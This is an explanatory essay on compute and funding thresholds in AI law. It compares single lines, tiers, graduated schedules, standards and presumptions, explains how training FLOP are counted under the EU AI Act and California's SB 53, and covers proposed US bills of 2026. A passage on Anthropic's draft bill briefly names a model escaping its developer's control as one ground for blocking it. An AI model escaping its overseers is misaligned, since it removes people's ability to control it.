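# Compute and funding thresholds in AI governance: fixed lines versus graduated rules

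## What a threshold decides and the forms it can take

A compute threshold is the amount of computation, set by a law on artificial intelligence (AI), above which a developer training a model takes on legal duties. The most common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, and some laws and bills add a sum of money, such as $500 million in yearly revenue. The main alternative is a rule that increases a developer's duties with the size of the project, so that no single number matters very much.

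In the United States, the choice was in open dispute at the end of 2026. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would slow progress on the most capable models. The same day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. Leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and Sacks complained that the threshold would impose costs on much smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Representative Greg Casar thought Amodei's plan was too weak and called for a ban on AI that humans cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls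 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Like Amodei and Sacks, he needs a way to specify which systems he means.

When Tam surveyed the field in *United States* in late 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the proposals for mandatory rules. California's law on frontier models was already in force, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027.

### Counting operations

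A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares compute with the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

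*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. (Real runs need more chips, since chips in use fall short of their rated speed.) Both runs reach the same total, so both cross the same threshold. Lawmakers can also set a threshold in FLOP per second, as the 2023 US executive order did for large computing clusters, but such a threshold applies to anyone who has enough hardware, regardless of how they use it.

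A threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high as one of 10^25, although the two look nearly alike in print. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 and about $70 million for a run of 10^26. These 2024 estimates assume a rental price that the two call optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. Heim and Koessler also report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that pace holds, the typical large run will grow tenfold in about 20 months, which equals the difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

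Each answer a trained model gives takes further operations, called inference compute. One answer needs far less compute than a training run, but a popular service gives so many answers that its inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds discussed here count only training compute, so a model with ten users and a model with a hundred million can count as the same size under the law.

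### Why governments sort projects by size

A model's error rate falls in a fairly regular way as its developer uses more compute, data and parameters, following patterns that researchers call scaling laws. A model that makes fewer errors tends to do more tasks well, including some dangerous ones, such as breaking into other people's computers. But the gains can be abrupt. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could hardly add or multiply, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct sum as wrong. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues, however, that the exact answer often matters in practice, and concludes that abilities will probably keep seeming to appear without warning. If so, tests on a small model are a poor guide to what a much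 larger one can do.

Larger training runs also cost more. Few universities or start-ups can pay for one at the frontier, so a high compute threshold exempts most of them and lets a public agency focus on a handful of companies. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when there are no users to count and no finished model to test.

Officials measure compute as a proxy for capability or risk because it tends to correlate with them. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a very crude proxy. Compute correlates with error rates, error rates with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose.

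President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. By then the European Union had adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that also included a compute threshold. California then passed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and uses a threshold of 10^26.

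### Precision and shape

The contrast between "bright-line" and "continuous" rules mixes two properties, precision and shape, which can occur in any combination. A rule is precise if anyone who has the figures can work out what it requires, without an official or a court having to judge. Its shape is whether the whole duty applies at once or increases by degrees.

| | The duty jumps | The duty grows |
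|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | All duties begin above 10^26 operations | An income tax schedule |
| **Left to judgment** | All duties begin once a model has "high-impact capabilities" | Negligence law, under which greater danger calls for greater care |

Income tax is calculated to the cent, but a pay rise that moves someone into a higher bracket doesn't make their bill jump, because the higher rate applies only to income above the start of that bracket. By contrast, the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities" takes judgment to apply, and a model that has such capabilities is subject to the full set of duties.

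Lawyers use "bright-line threshold" for a precise number at which a whole set of duties begins, and "standard" for a rule in general terms that someone must apply case by case. Economists call a threshold a notch if a small increase in the measured quantity at that point causes a jump in total cost.

Some arguments about thresholds concern precision, and others concern shape. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. That is a good reason to prefer a number to a phrase, but not to prefer a single line to a graduated schedule, which is just as predictable. The complaint that one extra percent of compute should not change a company's legal position is an objection to jumps, and replacing the number with a vague phrase would not address it.

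### Single lines, tiers, schedules, standards and presumptions

Most rules in force or under discussion take one of five forms. In the table below, C is training compute, and burden is in invented units, with the full set of duties equal to 100.

| Form | Rule | Burden at 5 × 10^24 | Burden at 5 × 10^25 | Burden at 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 100 if C is above 10^26, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
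| Tiers | 30 if C is above 10^25, and 70 more if C is above 10^26 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Graduated schedule | 50 × log10(C / 10^25) if C is above 10^25, otherwise 0 | 0 | 35 | 85 |
| Standard | 100 if an official finds high-impact capabilities | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 |
| Rebuttable presumption | As for the single line, unless one side shows that the line misleads | 0, unless the regulator shows such capabilities | 0, unless the regulator shows such capabilities | 100, unless the developer shows their absence |

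A tiered rule is a series of bright lines, each of which adds duties. It replaces one large jump with several smaller ones. The graduated schedule in the table adds 50 units for every tenfold increase in compute and has no jumps. A lawmaker could also make the burden proportional to the number of operations, but then a run of 10^27 would bear a hundred times the burden of a run of 10^25. That may suit a fee, but it is hard to see how a duty to test a model or publish a safety plan could grow in that way.

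Under a rebuttable presumption, the threshold decides the classification unless the developer or the regulator shows otherwise. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but its provider may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the line. This approach keeps most of the predictability of a single line while allowing unusual cases to be decided under a standard.

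Real bills mix these forms, including two American data center proposals described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The first would require every AI data center above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency. An operator that failed to report could face a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay. The reporting duty applies in full above the line, while the penalty is graduated, and the agency would have to exercise some judgment because the bill names no sum. The second, the Ratepayer Protection Act, passed the House in September 2026 and then stalled in the Senate. It would have state regulators consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. That charge would rise with the cost of the upgrades, but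 it could still jump from nothing to the full amount at the 100-megawatt line. A graduated charge avoids such a jump only if it starts from zero at the threshold.

A relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run to date, so it rises with each new record. With the largest run at 10^27, a threshold of one tenth would be 10^26 today. An entity-based rule depends on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, rather than on any one model. Lawmakers often combine tests of the model with tests of the company to define the covered developers, the companies to which a law's duties apply. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the test in the framework for federal rules that Anthropic published in June 2026. To be covered, a company must train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly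 AI research budget above $1 billion.

### Lines that trigger a closer look and lines that forbid

The same compute threshold can trigger very different rules. Under the AI Act, developers whose models reach 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, would halt development at the same threshold. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026) reports that during a pause nobody could train or modify a system at or above that size, except to make it safer or disable it, and that the government would adjust the number every year. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, confirms the figure and describes it as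 a hard ceiling, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in late 2026.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute line should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and that the results of that scrutiny should determine what the developer must do. In general, they hold that a cruder proxy should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Other fields already use thresholds this way. The Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a study of systemic risks from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

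A simple calculation supports the principle. Suppose that a fraction p of the models above a line are dangerous. Let a be the cost of imposing the duty on a harmless model, and b the net harm that the duty averts when the model is dangerous. The duty does more good than harm only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means that p must be greater than a / (a + b). To use invented figures, a report that costs $200,000 and would help to avert $100 million of harm is worth requiring if even 0.2% of the models above the line are dangerous. A ban that gives up $500 million of benefits to avert $1 billion of harm is worth imposing only if more than a third of them are dangerous. If danger rises with size, the ban therefore belongs at a higher line than the report. The US Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies has this structure. Investors must notify the Treasury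 of certain deals that involve AI systems above 10^23 operations, and the rule prohibits certain deals above 10^25.

Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill can accept the formula but reject the figures. If the damage is $1 trillion, the same ban breaks even once one model in 2,000 is dangerous. Much of the disagreement over where a prohibition should start is about b, and no method of counting operations will settle it.

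In Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause has a numerical threshold, but the permanent ban relies on a less precise standard. Precision matters more when the penalty is prison. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that its users could easily modify to reach that level. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, so a regulator would have to decide how broad the range must be, and a developer could not measure in advance whether a system was banned.

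A single law can keep the filter and the prohibition apart, as Anthropic's draft bill does, according to Baker Botts. Covered developers would have to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents. To block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to convince a federal judge of a foreseeable risk that the model will soon contribute to killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or to damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Amodei's later outline also ties blocking to capability. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the training or use of a model could be stopped if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. This prohibition also has a threshold, but it is set by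 capability, which is more closely tied to the danger than compute is and much harder to measure.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does give reason to cover. Both terms depend on the rule's purpose, so the same line can be over-inclusive as a ban and about right as a reporting rule. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn maintain that lines in FLOP will always be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. This is surely correct, but it is true of any proxy, and a lawmaker cannot learn from it how large the errors are.

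Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft, which sets its line at 10^25, would cover too many companies. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as writing in October 2026 that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On compute alone he has a point, given how much frontier models now use. But if the draft keeps the revenue and spending test of the June framework, a start-up could pass 10^25 and remain outside the law until it also met that test.

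Three invented cases show how the forms of rule behave.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations. A company trains a general-purpose model with 1% less than that, and a rival uses 1% more. No test could reliably tell the two models apart by their size. If the law should cover the rival's model, it should cover this one too, so the single line is slightly under-inclusive. In the units of the earlier table, the two companies bear burdens of 0 and 100 under the single line, 30 and 100 under the tiers, and 49.8 and 50.2 under the graduated schedule. A standard would treat the two models alike if the official applying it was consistent. The company may have stayed under the line on purpose. Heim and Koessler reply to worries about evasion that a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. That is true of large cuts, but a 1% cut sacrifices almost no capability. It may also be unclear which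 side of the line the company is on. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, usually adds around 1% to the total and has added as much as 14%, and rules differ on whether to count it.

**A large but harmless weather model.** A public institute trains a forecasting model on atmospheric data with 2 × 10^26 operations. The 2023 order applied to any model above 10^26, so the institute would have had to report, which makes the rule over-inclusive. The graduated schedule in the table would cut the institute's burden from 100 units to about 65, but that is still too much for a harmless model, and the burden would rise if the institute trained a larger one. Graduating the rule cannot fix this because compute is a poor proxy for this model's risk. A second condition would help. SB 53 covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable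 to a wide range of tasks, and a weather model meets none of these conditions. This makes the rule a little less precise, since somebody must decide how general a model has to be. Under a rebuttable presumption, the institute would be covered at first and could then argue that it should be exempt. That is tolerable where crossing the line brings paperwork, but under a ban the institute would have to stop work while it argued.

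**A small model with a dangerous skill.** A laboratory trains a model on genetic sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations, and it turns out to be good at designing pathogens. None of the numerical rules in the table places any burden on it. Newsom raised this kind of case when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Lowering the general line far enough to catch the model would be impractical, because on Heim and Koessler's figures a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000 in rented chips, and the law would then cover many ordinary projects. The AI Act's power to designate models below its line would not apply if the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The 2023 order's separate line for biological data would have caught it. Heim and Koessler are unsure that such a line makes sense, because data quality matters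 more than compute in biology, and because biological tools take about a hundred times less compute than general models, which puts them within reach of many laboratories. A standard that names the skill itself would cover the model whatever its size, but a regulator could apply it only after somebody had thought to test for the skill.

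## How training compute is counted

A developer has to estimate how many operations a training run used, either from the model's design or from the work the chips did. It must also decide which operations to count toward the model's total. The two estimation methods usually agree to within a factor of two, but different rules about what to count can produce totals that differ by a factor of ten.

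The European Commission set out its rules for counting training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) address many of the same questions in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The paper presents their own views, not the Commission's, and differs from the guidelines on several points.

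### Counting from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter. The "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. Together they make six operations per parameter per token:

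C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. This hardly matters for Llama, because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it. Erben and colleagues also made a more detailed count and got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 6% more than the formula gives. They would use the detailed count if a developer trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

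D, the number of training tokens, counts a token each time it is repeated. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. A small model trained on enough tokens can take more compute than a larger one. In another example, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. A model with six times as many parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22.

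A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would have a training compute of 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. Mistakenly counting all 1 trillion parameters would give 1.8 × 10^26, above both the European and Californian thresholds. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it is only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

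### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's rated speed, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier steps to finish. The European Commission applies the method to an image generator that took 200,000 hours to train on Nvidia's A100 chips. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 operations.

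This method can also be used to check the first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible, since large runs usually last two to four months.

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again when needed. The Commission leaves this repeated work out of the total, so a developer that reads utilisation from the chips' activity logs will overcount unless it subtracts the repeated work. Peak speed depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits per number typically doubles the speed, so a developer that switches format during a run has to calculate each phase separately.

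Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which the research organisation Epoch AI had enough data to use both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs differed by much more. They think regulators should mainly rely on the chip method because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. However, it cannot separate different kinds of work running on the same chip, which is a serious drawback under the Commission's rules because developers must count some kinds of work and leave out others.

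The same study recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. The main text specifies the geometric mean, but the annex specifies the harmonic mean. The choice can matter because if one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.27 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer judges its estimate to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission still asks for the figure to two significant digits.

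### What the operations cost

The chip method can also be used to estimate what a run at a given threshold would cost. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. Each dollar of hourly rent adds about $7 million to the cost of the run. Rents vary with the date and the contract. The table below assumes a round $3 an hour and covers only chip rental for the final run.

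| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^25 | Rent for 10^25 | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Rent for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 million | $42 million | 140 million | $421 million |
| 40% | 7 million | $21 million | 70 million | $211 million |
| 60% | 4.7 million | $14 million | 47 million | $140 million |

Heim and Koessler's estimates of $7 million and $70 million match this calculation's results at 40% utilisation and $1 an hour. At that utilisation, a cluster the size of Meta's would need about 18 days for 10^25 operations and about six months for 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which xAI had by July 2024, could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

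Cost is a less stable measure than compute. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. If two developers used the same amount of compute, slightly more than 10^26 operations, and rented chips at $2 an hour, one with 40% utilisation would spend about $140 million and be covered, while one with 60% would spend about $94 million and not be covered. If rents fell far enough, neither would be covered.

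### Which operations count

The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, and one of its recitals extends this to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a very large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission concludes from this that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For its lower line of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. Erben and colleagues propose a test narrower than the general rule, which would count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the current state of the model.

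California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

| Work | Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
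|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | Left out | Left out | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data is public | Left out if other models could use the data | No explicit rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, except for training the models that score answers | Counted, including the material the model generates | Counted |
| Training a larger model to distil from | Left out | Left out | No explicit rule |
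| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Merging models | All the merged models counted | Shared work counted once, and sometimes only the largest model | No explicit rule |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counted in full | Counted in full, with a discount for one-bit models | Counted in full, integers included |
| Answering users after release | Left out | Left out | Left out |

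Developers run many experiments before a large training run. The Commission does not count compute that helps only through what people learn from it, or compute used for purely diagnostic work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute on research without bringing its next model closer to the threshold. The compute does count if the developer reuses its output. For example, a developer that starts its final run from the parameters of an abandoned run must add the compute that produced those parameters.

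In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss over 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both kinds of computation, because the games depended on the program's skill at the time and would have been of little use for training another model. Language models have begun to use more compute for this kind of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training,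 the stage after pre-training, mainly to improve its reasoning.

Because smaller items would be tedious to track, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave them out of their detailed records if together they make up less than 20% of the total. They calculate that training Tülu 405B on preferred answers took only about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model that the Allen Institute for AI built it on. The regulator could still ask for the details if a technique that used little compute had a large effect on risk.

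Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher, but Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run it. The Commission's general rule seems to include this too, though its annex has no explicit provision for it. Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 400 billion parameters processes the same tokens to produce outputs for the student to imitate. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Running the teacher takes 8 × 10^24, even though it performs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. The teacher's own training might have taken 10^26 operations, none of which would count towards the student's total.

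The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main pre-training run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. As a guide, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. For a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that knew the figure could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 without exceeding the limit, while one that could not even estimate it could use only 3.3 × 10^24.

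SB 53 counts the original training run in a modified model's total, so even light fine-tuning of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations produces another frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude a small company that adds a little training to a downloaded model. SB 1047 would have addressed this case directly by setting a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for the fine-tuning alone.

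Merging models causes larger differences in the count. A developer can average the parameters of several models or combine the models into a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission includes the compute used to train the combined parameters, which most naturally means the sum across the models. Erben and colleagues accept a sum for some merged models, counting any shared starting point once, but for a mixture built from existing models they would count only the largest one. A mixture of ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 operations, while a sum would give 10^26. They argue that merging mostly combines abilities the models already had, but they concede that a developer could exploit the rule to hide compute and say regulators might have to change it.

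All three rules start from the principle that an operation on short, imprecise numbers counts as much as one on long numbers. Training with shorter numbers is cheaper, so the same threshold costs less to reach. SB 53 also counts integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction to ignore precision does not clearly add integer operations to the count. Erben and colleagues propose an exception for networks that store parameters in a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. They suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with about 0.16 for such networks, because the arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy. The count for a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would drop from 9 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^23 operations. This discount reflects energy use rather than the number of operations, and it conflicts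 with their own advice to count all operations equally.

All three rules leave out inference compute, even when a model uses a great deal of it to reason through each answer.

### One model on both sides of the line

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. How it is treated can substantially change a model's compute count. Suppose the developer of the invented mixture-of-experts model from earlier, whose training took 9 × 10^24 operations, first used an older model with 400 billion parameters to write 2.5 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions. The developer kept the best 500 billion tokens, never released them, and included them in the 30 trillion used for training.

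Generating the problems took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12), or 2 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission would count all of them, including those used on discarded text, because the developer could not have picked out the best tokens without generating the rest. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the Commission would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues would exclude the operations used to generate the problems, since another developer could train on the same problems. Their total stays at 9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

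Even the rule on discarded text can by itself determine whether the model crosses the line. If the Commission counted only the text that the developer kept, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, again below the line. If the developer put the data online for anyone to use, the Commission's exemption for public data would seem to apply, and the total would return to 9 × 10^24, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

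Erben and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. They also worry about treating a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which makes the Commission's reading closer to the Act. The Commission accepts the auditing argument only for public data, where a developer may be unable to tell which texts a machine wrote.

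In California, the same dispute could arise over a model trained with close to 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts the compute used in "the original training run" but doesn't specify whether that includes preparing the data. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that it does, even if the developer had reasonably left it out.

### When the estimate is due

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that its model will reach it. Developers usually know before they reach it, because they reserve chips well ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below, they must keep track of compute for as long as they develop the model. The notification must explain how the developer arrived at the figure.

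How early a developer can know a model's training compute depends on its planning. According to Erben and colleagues, a company typically plans its computing infrastructure three to twelve months ahead, runs small experiments in the last two to six weeks before training, and commits chips to the final design at most two weeks before the start. They think the duty to notify should arise at this last point, when the estimate is reliable but the company has not yet spent most of the compute. Since the company then has two weeks to notify the Commission, the Commission may hear about the model only after training has begun, which is early enough to plan an assessment but too early to assess much.

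SB 53 also applies before training is complete. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and it counts the compute they intend to use along with the compute they have already used.

### What outsiders can estimate

Anyone can apply the design formula to a model whose developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens. Few developers publish their training compute, and fewer explain how they estimated it, so outsiders have to work from partial information, such as the size of a cluster and the length of a run. Erben and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sevilla and others at Epoch AI, which found that the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. This agreement is encouraging, but both estimates could still be wrong, and researchers can compare them only for models whose inputs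 are at least partly known.

Estimates of training compute can vary widely when the public knows little more than the number of chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on about 25,000 A100s. If the run lasted 60 days at 20% utilisation, the total would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it lasted 120 days at 60%, the total would be about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Both pairs of assumptions are within the normal range for large models, but they put GPT-4 on opposite sides of the European threshold.

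A model's performance offers a rougher check on its reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look into any model that performs unusually well for the compute reported. The developer could have understated the total or found a more efficient way to train.

Regulators can get more information than the public can. The AI Act lets them request technical documentation, including training time and energy consumption, and they can estimate compute from energy use and compare the result with the developer's figure. Cloud companies also have billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, some developers own their data centers or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, and a developer could split a run among several providers. Even complete records of chip use would only put an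 upper limit on the size of a training run, since the same chips may also have served users or run experiments.

Answering some of the boundary questions requires the developer's internal records. An outsider cannot see how much synthetic text a developer discarded, how many attempts a model made during reinforcement learning, or whether an earlier model supplied some of the parameters. The records can also be unwieldy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip.

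Averages are also easier to falsify. Suppose a developer uses 1.8 × 10^25 operations but reports 9 × 10^24, after halving both the number of tokens and the number of chip-hours in its documents. The two methods would still agree, so the false report would pass the test proposed by Erben and colleagues, who would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. To detect it, a regulator would need the original logs, a cloud provider's records or an employee willing to talk. California's legislature anticipated some of this difficulty. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model meets it.

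## The compute lines in force and what crossing them triggers

Four current laws attach duties to a model's training compute: the EU's AI Act and the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. The European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

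### Europe's two lines

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels, but it sets a compute threshold only for the upper one, at 10^25 operations. The lower level covers any general-purpose model, which the Act defines as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Those qualities can't be calculated, so the Commission's guidelines add an indicative test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula in the previous section.

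The test is only indicative, so the Act's wording prevails where the two conflict. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 could be general-purpose if it were versatile enough.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

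A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider keeps the duties of the lower level, takes on those described earlier, and must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Fines at either level can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European rule therefore has two tiers, with a standard at the lower level and a rebuttable presumption at the upper one.

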